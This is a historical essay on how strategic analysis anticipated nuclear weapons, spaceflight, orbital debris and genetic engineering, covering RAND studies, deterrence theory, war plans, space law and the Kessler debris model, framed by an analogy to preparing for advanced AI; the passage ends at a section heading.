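RAND's analysts received data on the new designs from Los Alamos late in 1951, nearly two years after Truman's decision. A small team worked out the implications and in March 1952 began briefing the Air Force, the Defense Department and other agencies. The written summary, RAND's *Implications of Large-Yield Nuclear Weapons* (1952), is dated 10 July.

The team considered bombs of up to 25 megatons, equal to 25 million tons of TNT and more than a thousand times the power of the Nagasaki bomb. One such bomb would demolish houses more than seven miles away, so accuracy mattered much less. If bomber crews aimed so poorly that half their bombs fell more than 8,000 feet from the target, a large atomic bomb of 150 kilotons would have a 5 percent chance of destroying a sturdy target such as a steel plant, according to RAND. A 25-megaton bomb would have an 80 percent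 chance.

In *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense* (1952), one of the papers behind the summary, Charles Hitch and William Capron estimated that fewer than sixty 25-megaton bombs could destroy at least 80 percent of Soviet capacity in steel, aluminium, oil, aircraft engines and airframes, and would kill about 15 million people. Attacking a shorter list of targets that avoided plants near large cities would still kill about 7 million, and attacking several hundred plants would kill 30 or 40 million or more. Hitch and Capron concluded that the bomb would destroy whole areas however carefully planners chose their targets.

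They also found that the Soviet Union would gain more from hydrogen bombs than the United States. American atomic bombs could already cripple Soviet industry, but the Soviet Union had fewer bombs, less experience of long-range bombing and a larger economy to attack. Hydrogen bombs could make up for these disadvantages, because Soviet crews could stop American industry from mobilising for years by dropping only fifty, even with little skill.

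Franck's group had suggested that the United States spread out its cities and factories. RAND's team rejected this because rebuilding would cost too much and an attacker could change targets or make more bombs. They recommended some shelters, air defences and reserves of military equipment, but above all protecting the bombers of Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force responsible for nuclear attack. An enemy might not attack if enough bombers could survive to retaliate.

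The analysts were less sure about politics. They wrote that an exchange of such weapons against cities would be national suicide for both sides, and that "total victory might become an obsolete concept". They suggested that the main problem in a war might be keeping it under control, which could mean accepting limited aims. They added that these problems might have to be faced soon and that "we cannot afford to postpone consideration of them". They still ended by urging the government to develop the weapons as fast as possible.

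The RAND study came two years and five months too late for Truman's decision, but it probably would not have changed his mind, since it recommended the course he had chosen. Some of its reasoning had also appeared in 1949, when the commissioners warned that the weapon might make the United States more vulnerable than the Soviet Union, because ships could deliver huge bombs to American ports. RAND mainly added the numbers and an emphasis on protecting the bombers.

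On 1 November 1952, less than four months after the written summary, the United States carried out its first full test, at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific. The device weighed about 80 tons, too heavy for any aircraft to carry, and exploded with a force of about ten megatons. Strategic analysis of the new weapon reached the public later. RAND had hired Brodie in 1951, and his *Military Implications of Nuclear Weapon Developments* (1953) gave an unclassified account that appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1954.

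### Vulnerable bombers and secure retaliation

Brodie in 1946 and RAND in 1952 had both said that retaliation must be certain enough to deter an attack, but neither had shown in detail how an attacker might prevent retaliation. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at RAND, came to that problem through the Air Force's routine question in 1951 about where to put its overseas bomber bases.

Most American bombers could not reach the Soviet Union and return without refuelling, so there was an obvious case for stationing them nearby, in Europe, North Africa and Asia. Wohlstetter and his colleagues pointed out that these bases were also close to Soviet bombers, which could attack with little warning and destroy much of the force on the ground. They compared basing plans by how many targets the United States could still destroy, for the same money, after a Soviet surprise attack. The best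 plan kept the bombers in the United States and used the overseas airfields only for brief refuelling stops. The full report came out in April 1954, but the Air Force had accepted its main recommendation the year before.

The study changed how strategists compared nuclear forces. Suppose one country has 1,000 bombers and would lose 95 percent of them in a surprise attack, while its rival has 200 and would lose half. The first country would have only 50 left to retaliate with, while its rival would have 100. Wohlstetter argued in his 1959 article *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the surviving bombers would still have to receive orders, reach the enemy and get past its defences. Strategists called weapons that could survive an attack and do all this a secure second-strike force. The clearest example was the Polaris missile submarine, which the Soviet Union could not easily find under the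 sea. The first went on patrol in November 1960.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked with RAND, explained why secure forces matter to both sides. In a 1958 paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, he imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may think the same of him. Two countries that both want peace could start a war in the same way.

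A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose being struck first would cost a country 100, in whatever units measure the damage. Striking first would cost it only 20, because the attack would destroy most of the enemy's weapons and the rest could do only limited harm. If neither side strikes, the cost is zero. Call the chance that the enemy is about to attack *p*:

expected cost of waiting = 100 × *p*

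cost of striking first = 20

Waiting is worse than striking first when 100 × *p* is more than 20, that is, when *p* is above 20 percent. If the enemy puts its missiles in submarines, retaliation would be severe and striking first would bring a loss of 80, so the threshold rises to 80 percent.

The difference matters most when there is a false alarm. If a faulty radar makes leaders think that the chance of attack has risen from 5 to 30 percent, striking is the better choice with a threshold of 20 percent but not with one of 80 percent. Each side's estimate also depends on the other's. If a government's rival has a threshold of 20 percent, the government knows that a small scare could lead the rival to strike. It therefore raises its own estimate of an attack, which gives the rival more reason for fear. A scare has much less effect when both thresholds are 80 percent.

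A country may therefore be safer when its enemy's weapons are hard to destroy. Defences can also be dangerous. If a missile shield could stop a weakened retaliation but not a full first strike, it might reduce the losses from striking first from 80 to 40 while leaving the losses from being struck first at 100, and the threshold would fall by half. Both conclusions would have seemed strange to most military planners before 1945.

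### The arsenal and the war plan

The United States built weapons much faster than strategists developed these ideas. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* traces the official yearly figures to releases by the Secretary of Energy in 1993 and the Pentagon in 2010. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency 2024* (2024) confirms that the stockpile peaked at 31,255 weapons in 1967.

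| Year | Strategic thinking | Decisions and events | US warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Brodie's essay; Project RAND's first report | Baruch presents his plan for international control | 9 |
| 1950 | General review of strategy (NSC 68) | Truman orders hydrogen bomb work | 299 |
| 1952 | RAND's hydrogen bomb study | First full hydrogen bomb test | 841 |
| 1954 | Wohlstetter's basing study | Bravo test | 1,703 |
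| 1958 | Schelling's paper on surprise attack | | 7,345 |
| 1960 | | First integrated war plan; first Polaris patrol | 18,638 |
| 1962 | | Cuban missile crisis | 25,540 |
| 1967 | | Stockpile peaks | 31,255 |

The stockpile grew elevenfold between Wohlstetter's report and the first integrated war plan. Military planners drew up that plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan or SIOP-62, in 1960 to coordinate the services' nuclear forces. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, describes the plan as essentially a massive strike on military, urban and industrial targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. It would have killed an estimated 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

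A Soviet city the size of Nagasaki would have received three 80-kiloton weapons, whose combined force was twelve times that of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. One cause was the level of certainty planners required. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found evidence that they wanted as much as a 97 percent assurance of destroying the first 200 aiming points. If one weapon has, say, a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, two have a 91 percent chance and three have a 97 percent chance.

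Another cause was that the planners counted damage from blast but not from fire. In 1952 RAND's team had predicted firestorms across a bombed city, and had expected heat to matter more with hydrogen bombs than with atomic ones. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) draws on research by Lynn Eden, who found that war planners still ignored fire damage for decades because they thought it too hard to predict. Because they underestimated the damage each weapon would do, they seemed to need more weapons.

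Many people with authority over the plan disliked it. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower reportedly said it frightened "the devil out of me", and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, objected to the "fantastic" levels of fallout. Some senior commanders complained that it would be a "hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy", according to the Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004). *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) summarises a proposal that the White House aide Carl Kaysen made during that year's Berlin crisis, for a much smaller surprise attack on the Soviet Union's long-range forces. But the next plan, SIOP-63, the first revised under McNamara, was still massively destructive, according to the Archive. It was in force during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, as Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic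 Target Planning Staff* (1964) shows.

Strategists had more success with measures to prevent an accidental or mistaken war. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND recommended locks to prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons in NATO countries in June 1962. Several people, including Schelling, had suggested a direct line between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis important messages took hours to arrive, and the two governments agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963. In both cases the analysis came before the decision but after the United States had deployed thousands of weapons.

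### How much influence did the strategists have?

In *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), the historian Francis Gavin describes the familiar account that gives RAND's strategists much of the credit for the absence of nuclear war as overstated at best, and at worst as having little to do with what happened. In this account, which he calls the "Wizards of Armageddon" story, Brodie, Wohlstetter and Schelling worked out how deterrence functions, politicians learned from them, and both superpowers came to understand that neither could win.

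Some of the evidence that strategists influenced policy is solid. Kent recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that RAND analysts moved into the Pentagon under McNamara. Hitch took charge of the Pentagon's budget in 1961. The hotline, the locks and Wohlstetter's recommendation on bases all became policy, but it is harder to say how much each owed to the strategists. Longer-range bombers, for example, would have reduced the need for overseas bases anyway.

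The historian Bruce Kuklick, the strategists' harshest critic, wrote that they "groped in the dark" and that their ideas "had little causal impact". According to *Blind Oracles*, a review of Kuklick's 2006 book in Origins, their work had little influence on Eisenhower, who disliked abstract theory. In the 1950s the Air Force generally ignored RAND's suggestions unless they supported a request for more money. Wohlstetter's study was an exception, since he offered the Air Force a cheaper way to do the job.

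Kuklick accepts that experts gained influence under Kennedy but does not think their influence improved policy. In his view, Kennedy's advisers misunderstood the Cuban missile crisis, credited their own careful escalation for the outcome and then applied the same method in Vietnam, with terrible results. This criticism is compatible with the claim that experts had no influence only if the two apply to different decades. Kuklick still does not want governments to give up on experts, because the alternative is to leave decisions to habit, authority or chance.

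Rosenberg objects that nuclear strategy consists of "concrete decisions regarding war plans, budgets, forces, and deployments", not concepts or policy statements. By that standard, the war plan SIOP-62 is better evidence of American strategy in 1960 than anything Schelling wrote. Burr's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* quotes an officer who thought that Strategic Air Command wanted so much destruction because it brought the organisation prestige and a larger budget. Officials who proposed significantly smaller forces in 1960 and 1961 lost to what the National Security Archive calls "more powerful interests".

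New ideas could also take years to reach the war plans. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger's first briefing on the war plan, in January 1969, startled them, partly because its options seemed too catastrophic to be believable in a crisis, according to the National Security Archive. RAND's team had raised the problem of controlling a nuclear war seventeen years earlier.

Gavin raises another problem with the familiar account, which is that American leaders did not act as if they accepted the theory of deterrence. Under that theory, a force that could survive an attack and retaliate would have been enough, but they kept looking for an advantage, investing in more accurate missiles and better ways to track Soviet submarines. He thinks they wanted more from nuclear weapons than the theory allowed, including the protection of distant allies who might otherwise build their own bombs.

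The political scientist Rovner, in *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?*, separates how American leaders planned their forces from how leaders behaved in crises. American leaders never based their forces on Brodie's conclusion, and in 1955 Eisenhower even suggested that nuclear weapons could be used "like a bullet or anything else". But in one crisis after another, leaders with very different personalities and governments drew back. Brodie expected this, though it doesn't show that anyone learned it from him, since the destruction of Hiroshima was itself a strong reason for caution. *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* (2019) says it is hard to explain with full confidence why no one has used nuclear weapons since 1945.

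The strategists therefore had the most influence when they proposed specific measures to make weapons safer or harder to destroy. They had less influence on how many weapons the United States built and where it aimed them. Still, it would be unfair to treat the size of the arsenal simply as a rejection of their advice, since in 1952 RAND's own team had urged the government to develop hydrogen bombs as fast as it could.

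### Fallout and nuclear winter

Even the most careful strategists did not account for all of the weapons' effects. In 1952 RAND's team counted blast, heat and the immediate burst of gamma rays but left out fallout, the radioactive dust that comes down after an explosion. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the two cities they had to learn from, were misleading guides to fallout because both bombs had exploded high in the air. *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a record of later congressional hearings, includes testimony that local fallout caused none of the casualties in either city. RAND's team assumed that bombs would also explode in the air, at 5,000 to 8,000 feet.

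On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb near the surface of Bikini Atoll in a test called Bravo. The designers expected a yield of about six megatons, but the actual yield was fifteen. The explosion sucked up pulverised coral, which fell as radioactive ash on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September. The Atomic Energy Commission later reported that the fallout had seriously contaminated about 7,000 square miles. A single bomb could therefore threaten people far beyond its blast, including those in countries that were not at war.

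Experts had partly foreseen fallout before the Bravo test. Frisch and Peierls warned in 1940 that the wind would spread radioactive material, and the General Advisory Committee warned of contamination in 1949. In 1953 RAND itself held a conference on the worldwide effects of radioactivity from nuclear explosions. But until Bravo, strategists planned shelters and calculated casualties without a good estimate of how much fallout would land nearby or how far it would reach.

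Nuclear winter took much longer to discover. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War*. They had set out to study damage to the ozone layer, but realised that smoke from burning forests, cities and oil might block much of the sunlight over the northern hemisphere. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke and dust could make the interiors of continents freeze for weeks or months, even in summer, and that crops might fail in countries no bomb had hit. Other scientists soon calculated a milder cooling, and researchers still disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere.

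By then the American stockpile had peaked sixteen years earlier. Turco's group used computer models of the atmosphere and experience from studying dust storms on Mars. RAND's team had neither in 1952, but its report already included the firestorms that would produce the smoke.

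## Spaceflight, 1945 to the present: early on satellites and law, late on debris

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who works on the future of AI, made the comparison between AI and the moon landing in 2026. His imagined forecasters from before the industrial revolution would have been right about the capacity for thinking about space strategy. By July 1969 American analysts had been studying satellites for 23 years, and the two countries racing to the moon had signed a treaty on what they could do there. But governments were much less prepared for some of the other hard-to-reverse decisions they made about space.

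### RAND's satellite studies

In March 1946 the US Navy proposed a joint satellite programme. General Curtis LeMay, who oversaw research for the Army Air Forces, thought of space operations as an extension of air operations, and gave Project RAND three weeks to produce a rival study. *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946) is mostly about engineering. According to Hall's *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (1992), RAND thought a satellite was feasible but useless for carrying weapons. RAND suggested using it to watch the weather, photograph enemy territory and relay messages.

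Nine months later Jimmy Lipp, the head of RAND's missile division, predicted that the world would regard the first nation to succeed in space as the leader in military and scientific techniques. He asked his readers to imagine the "consternation and admiration" Americans would feel on discovering that another country had launched a satellite first. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik ten years and eight months later.

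In March 1948, a group of civilian scientists advising the Defense Department agreed that a satellite was feasible, but found that neither the Navy nor the Air Force had shown a use that justified the cost. They recommended postponing construction and leaving further studies to RAND. RAND therefore had several years to think about satellites before anyone had to decide whether to build one. In 1949 it held a conference on their political and psychological effects, in which Bernard Brodie took part.

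In October 1950 Paul Kecskemeti, a social scientist at RAND, asked whether the Soviet Union would tolerate a foreign satellite overhead. He thought Moscow would see an orbiting camera as a major threat, because its "fear of loss of secrecy is constant and intense" (quoted in *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*, Invention & Technology). He suggested first launching an experimental satellite into an equatorial orbit, which would not cross Soviet territory.

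Few other organisations could have done this work. The CIA's *RAND Report*, which comments on one of the satellite studies, objects that flying over a country might breach its neutrality. But the agency admitted it had "no way of evaluating psychological value or effects", and advised against starting the project.

### A scientific satellite with a second purpose

Every country controls the air above its territory, but in the early 1950s nobody had settled how far up that control extended. This mattered to President Eisenhower, who feared a surprise attack and knew little about Soviet forces. In 1954 RAND estimated that a reconnaissance satellite could take 30 million pictures a year. In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended launching a small research satellite first. If other governments let it pass overhead,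 they would find it harder to object to a later one with a camera.

The National Security Council's *NSC 5520* (1955) turned this idea into policy. The United States would try to launch a satellite weighing five to ten pounds during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme from July 1957 to December 1958. The Council wanted international sponsorship, but only on terms that did not suggest a need for "prior consent" from the countries the satellite passed over. Preliminary studies had found no obstacle in international law. The cost would be about $20 million.

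The Council also took up Lipp's point about prestige, warning that a Soviet success might weaken other countries' determination to resist communist threats. Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to Eisenhower, wrote in an annex that this was "a race that we cannot afford to lose". He wanted the United States to announce its plan publicly before the Soviet Union could make a similar offer, and to start work at once on a more advanced satellite in case the Soviets quickly outdid the first.

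Eisenhower approved the policy on 27 May 1955. In July, his press secretary's *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955) presented the satellite as a contribution to the Geophysical Year. Hall calls the satellite a "stalking horse" for military reconnaissance, though historians still argue about how much this motive influenced the decision.

### Sputnik

Officials acted on the legal advice more than on the warning about prestige. They gave the satellite a low priority so that it would not delay missiles, and they passed over an Army team under the German engineer Wernher von Braun that might have launched one in 1956. In July 1957 the director of the CIA told Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite that year. Quarles limited spending on the reconnaissance satellite the same month.

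The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October, and Congress and the press reacted much as Lipp had predicted. Eisenhower was calmer, and at a meeting six days later he told the National Security Council that it was important to keep to the existing programme, which he considered "well-reasoned and deliberately planned". Quarles pointed out that the Soviets had unintentionally done the United States a favour, because Sputnik had crossed dozens of countries without their permission and none had protested.

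RAND had identified two things at stake, and Eisenhower seems to have cared more about the right to fly over the Soviet Union than about being first. He therefore did not simply ignore good advice, but he did underestimate the political damage of coming second, which his own advisers had warned of in writing.

After Sputnik, many more people had to form a view on space. A congressional committee felt "a real need" for an authoritative, plain-language account and asked RAND to write *Astronautics and Its Applications*. In March 1958, Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee recommended a measured pace in *Introduction to Outer Space*. By the time of the National Aeronautics and Space Council's *Draft Statement of U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (1959), officials had separate policies for reconnaissance satellites, human spaceflight and international principles. According to Hall, they noted that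 a United Nations committee had accepted that spacecraft on peaceful missions could pass over any territory. The United States recovered its first spy satellite photographs in August 1960. The Soviet Union objected to such satellites until about 1963, by which time it had its own.

### Rules for the moon and planets

Lawyers had started earlier than RAND. In 1932 the Czech lawyer Vladimír Mandl published a short book on space law, arguing that a country's sovereignty should end where its airspace ends. In 1951 the American lawyer John Cobb Cooper took up the question of how high that sovereignty extends. Neither had much direct influence on governments, but when the United Nations set up a committee on outer space in the late 1950s, its members had a small legal literature to draw on.

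The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles in 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967, thirty months before the first crewed moon landing. The treaty bars countries from claiming the moon or any other celestial body as their territory, putting nuclear weapons in orbit or building military bases on the moon. It also makes governments responsible for what their private companies do in space.

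The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 succeeded where the Baruch Plan of 1946 had failed, and timing is probably part of the reason. In 1946 the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union was trying to catch up. In 1967 neither country knew who would reach the moon first, so each had reason to fear the other's claims and little of its own to give up. The drafters did not say whether a company may own the minerals it digs up, and governments still disagree about this. They also set no limit on leaving dead satellites in orbit.

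Biologists also raised their concerns early. After Sputnik, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that spacecraft would carry microbes to the moon and Mars and spoil the search for life there. The US National Academy of Sciences passed a resolution on the problem in February 1958, and an international committee proposed a code of conduct that year, before the first spacecraft hit the moon in September 1959. In 1964 COSPAR, the international committee on space research, set a standard that the chance of a lander carrying even one living organism to a planet should be below one in 10,000.

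Engineers baked NASA's two Viking landers for more than a day before they left for Mars in 1975, to avoid carrying microbes from Earth. The rules for the moon were weaker. NASA had relaxed its heat sterilisation requirement after some engineers blamed the process for failures in the early Ranger moon probes.

NASA also planned for the opposite danger, that astronauts might bring lunar microbes back to Earth. It built a quarantine laboratory and kept the Apollo 11 crew isolated until 21 days after they left the moon. But when the capsule landed in the Pacific, the crew opened the hatch to the outside air. The historian Dagomar Degroot concluded in 2023 that the quarantine would probably not have contained a dangerous organism, and that some officials knew this. NASA had foreseen the danger years ahead and budgeted for it, but didn't want to leave three astronauts in a hot, rolling capsule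 until a crane could lift it aboard a ship.

### The Apollo decision

The RAND engineer Robert Salter thought the main obstacle to interplanetary travel was the will to pay for it. In *Engineering Techniques in Relation to Human Travel at Upper Altitudes* (1952), he wrote that people could probably make such flights within his lifetime if their survival depended on it, but that otherwise "it may be many generations before such a program is attempted". He did not consider that a government might fund a similar program for prestige.

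On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. A few days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April President Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space programme that promised "dramatic results" and that the United States could win, suggesting a laboratory in orbit, a trip around the moon or a moon landing. Johnson consulted NASA, the Pentagon, von Braun and a few businessmen, and replied within eight days. On 25 May, 43 days after Gagarin's flight, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the moon before the end of the decade.

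The technical analysis behind this was respectable. A NASA committee had chosen a moon landing as a long-term goal in 1959, and in February 1961 another NASA group judged that it could be done by about 1970. Von Braun thought the Soviet Union might win a race to put a laboratory in orbit. But a landing would require both countries to have a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so he expected the Soviet lead to matter much less and thought the United States had an excellent chance of landing first.

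The strategic analysis was thinner. On 8 May James Webb, the head of NASA, and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, sent Johnson a memorandum defending large projects undertaken for national prestige, arguing that achievements in space were part of the Cold War. They did not examine in any depth how long the prestige would last, how the Soviet Union would respond or what NASA should do after a landing. Kennedy's advisers also assumed that the Soviet Union was racing to the moon. Its leaders did not approve a programme to land a cosmonaut there until August 1964, so for three years the United States was competing with a project that did not yet exist. The Manhattan Project's scientists had made a similar mistake about Germany.

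Two earlier studies might have slowed Kennedy down. In December 1960 a panel of Eisenhower's scientists estimated that a Moon landing would cost $26 billion to $38 billion more than existing plans, and found little scientific reason to send people. The previous month the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, had given NASA a long report on how space activities might affect society. It covered communications satellites, weather forecasting, the supply of engineers and the possible discovery of intelligent life elsewhere. But the report mostly proposed further research, and NASA never carried out most of it. There is no sign that the report influenced Kennedy.

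Apollo met its deadline and cost about $25 billion. The quick decision succeeded on its own terms, and a longer inquiry might have led to no landing. But it came with no plan for what to do afterwards. NASA cancelled the last three planned missions, and no one has landed on the moon since December 1972.

### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. It also released a vast number of fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt around the planet. The radiation damaged the solar cells and electronics of satellites passing through the belt, and they lost power. Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, soon began to fail, and so did Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after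 the test.

The physicist Nicholas Christofilos had predicted the effect in 1957, and the United States confirmed it with three small nuclear explosions in 1958. When astronomers objected to the larger test, Kennedy told reporters that James Van Allen, who discovered the natural radiation belts, did not expect the test to affect them. The government's experts had misjudged the size of the effect, and some of the electrons stayed in orbit for years.

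The error did serious but limited damage, because the belt decayed and governments learned from it quickly. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They signed it mainly because of fallout, but the treaty also ended this danger to satellites.

### Orbital debris

Debris stays in orbit for a long time. In June 1961 an American rocket stage exploded in orbit and left about 300 fragments, more than all the other objects people had put into space. Operators kept leaving spent rockets and dead satellites in orbit for the next two decades. They did this because it was the cheapest option and space seemed very large, not because any government had chosen it as a policy.

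In 1978 Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, two NASA scientists, published a paper that borrowed its method from theories about the asteroid belt. Objects in low orbit often meet at about ten kilometres a second, and at that speed a collision can break two satellites into thousands of pieces. Each piece can then hit something else. If the objects are spread evenly through a region and move in random directions, a simple formula gives the expected number of collisions:

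collisions per year = *N*² × *A* × *v* ÷ (2 × *V*)

*N* is the number of objects, *A* the area within which two of them would touch, *v* their relative speed and *V* the volume of the region. The region between 500 and 1,500 kilometres up has a volume of about 680 billion cubic kilometres. If it holds 4,000 objects, roughly the number tracked in the late 1970s, and *A* is ten square metres and *v* ten kilometres a second, there will be about 0.037 collisions a year, or one every 27 years. With 8,000 objects, there will be one about every seven years. Doubling the number of objects quadruples the number of collisions, because there are twice as many objects and each has twice as many others to hit.

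Air resistance usually brings debris down from 400 kilometres within a few years, but from 900 kilometres this can take centuries. When collisions at some altitude produce fragments faster than the air removes them, the amount of debris will keep growing even if nobody launches anything more. Kessler and Cour-Palais thought a belt of debris could begin to form before 2000 and become a serious problem in the following century. In 2006 the NASA scientists Jer-Chyi Liou and Nicholas Johnson calculated that debris at some altitudes had already passed this point.

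Engineers who read the 1978 paper could act on it. Kessler and others found that leftover fuel was making old Delta rocket stages explode, and from 1981 the manufacturer had the stages burn it off. Governments moved more slowly. The main space agencies agreed in 2002 that satellites in low orbit should come down within 25 years of finishing their work. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, creating more than 3,000 trackable fragments, and later that year the United Nations endorsed voluntary debris guidelines. In February 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working American one over Siberia, adding about 2,000 more fragments.

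By early 2026 about 14,000 satellites were working, and around two-thirds of them belonged to Starlink, the internet network that the American company SpaceX began launching in 2019. The European Space Agency estimates from models that about 54,000 objects larger than ten centimetres are in orbit, including satellites, along with 1.2 million pieces between one and ten centimetres. These smaller pieces are mostly too small to track but large enough to disable a spacecraft. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million more satellites to serve as data centres.

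Working satellites can steer out of the way, so the formula overstates the danger from them. SpaceX also flies Starlink low enough for dead satellites to fall out of orbit within a few years, and in 2026 it began moving thousands of its satellites lower. But not all of its rivals take the same care. In August 2024 the upper stage of a Chinese rocket broke into hundreds of pieces about 800 kilometres up, after delivering satellites for a competing network.

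No treaty limits debris. The United States has the strictest major rule. Since September 2024, newly launched satellites that need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission must leave low orbit within five years of finishing their missions. In 2023 the commission issued its first fine for debris, charging the television company Dish $150,000 for leaving a satellite in the wrong orbit.

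| Analysis | Decision it bore on | Lead time | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipp on prestige, February 1947 | Satellite policy, May 1955 | 8 years 3 months | Repeated in the policy, but given low priority |
| Kecskemeti on overflight, October 1950 | Satellite policy, May 1955 | 4 years 7 months | The policy followed similar reasoning |
| Mandl on space law, 1932 | Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | About 35 years | Indirect |
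| Academy resolution on contamination, February 1958 | First impact on the moon, September 1959 | 1 year 7 months | Rules for planets kept, rules for the moon relaxed |
| Brookings report, November 1960 | Apollo, May 1961 | 6 months | None visible |
| Christofilos on trapped electrons, 1957 | Starfish Prime, July 1962 | About 5 years | Known, but experts misjudged the scale |
| Kessler and Cour-Palais, 1978 | First satellites, 1957 | −21 years | None possible |
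| Kessler and Cour-Palais, 1978 | First large Starlink launch, 2019 | 41 years | Partial, mostly voluntary |

### How far the moon analogy goes

Most of the capacity that Cotton-Barratt's forecasters would have predicted had little to do with space. Between 1750 and 1950 the world became much richer and more populous, and governments and universities began to pay many people to do research. RAND existed because the Air Force wanted advice on air war, but when RAND needed to know how people might react to a satellite, it could call on political scientists and sociologists, whose professions had not existed in 1750. Specialised work on space strategy began only eleven years before Sputnik, but it could draw on all these existing resources from the start.

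General growth of that kind is reliable over centuries but almost useless over a few years. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's capacity for strategic thinking grew a hundredfold in those 200 years, or about 2.3 percent a year. At that rate, it would grow by only 12 percent in five years. To grow a hundredfold in five years, it would have to multiply by two and a half every year.

Somebody in 1750 could therefore have been confident without knowing how people would reach the moon or who would study the problem, but nobody can be as confident about a transition that lasts five or ten years. Cotton-Barratt expects AI itself to supply the missing growth. That may be right, but the history of spaceflight is not evidence for it, because rockets did not make anyone better at thinking about rockets.

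The analogy also depends on treating the Moon landing as the event to prepare for. Kennedy committed to the landing eight years earlier, when RAND, NASA and a community of space lawyers all existed, and he decided in six weeks with little help from any of them on the strategic questions. Debris is harder to reconcile with the optimistic view. The physics behind Kessler and Cour-Palais's calculation was well known when Sputnik flew, and RAND could have done the calculation quickly, but apparently no one with influence thought to ask for it.

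## Genetic engineering, 1962 to 1986: scientists who paused before proceeding

The first serious paper on orbital debris appeared two decades after Sputnik. In genetics, warnings came before the technology, and biologists were arguing about altering genes ten years before anyone could move one between species. In 1974 they agreed to stop some of their own experiments until they better understood the dangers. But the early warnings were mostly about changing people, whereas the experiments they stopped involved bacteria.

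### The warnings of the 1960s

In November 1962 the Ciba Foundation, a scientific charity in London, invited eminent scientists to discuss the future of humanity. Several expected biologists to gain control of human heredity, and they disagreed about how to use it. The geneticist Hermann Muller wanted couples to be free to use sperm from outstanding donors. Joshua Lederberg preferred treating people's bodies to changing the genes they would pass on.

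Rollin Hotchkiss, another geneticist, pointed out in 1965 that governments would find it hard to regulate changes to an individual's genes, because doctors could make them in private, even in secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972) quotes him among many others who worried about the new biology.

The best-known warning came from Marshall Nirenberg, a biochemist who had helped decipher the genetic code. In *Will Society Be Prepared?* (1967), an editorial in *Science*, he guessed that scientists would program cells with artificial genetic messages within 25 years, and bacteria perhaps within five. Both guesses were good, as biologists first put foreign genes to work in bacteria in 1973 and doctors began the first approved trial of gene therapy in 1990. Nirenberg expected scientists to be able to do this "long before" anyone could assess the long-term consequences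 or agree on goals. He thought people should not reprogram their own cells until they were wise enough to do it well.

Lederberg shared Nirenberg's worry but disagreed with his remedy. In his reply, *Dangers of Reprogramming Cells*, he warned that the public might misunderstand Nirenberg and undercut the research that would provide the wisdom Nirenberg called for. He did not see how anyone could learn what such experiments implied without doing some of them, and he thought the world could recover from an isolated experiment. This argument is good for treating a single patient but weaker for a microbe that can multiply and spread.

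People who worried about genetics soon had institutions, which the atomic scientists had lacked. A private institute for ethics and the life sciences opened at Hastings-on-Hudson, New York, in 1969, and Georgetown University founded another in 1971. That year the Senate voted unanimously for a national commission on medical science and society, but the House never considered the proposal. Much of this activity concerned human reproduction, inherited disease and organ transplants. In November 1972 the Congressional Research Service listed worries that included deformed babies, experiments on embryos and the political abuse of power over human development. A month earlier Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had published the first successful joining of DNA from different species.

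### From one cancelled experiment to a general pause

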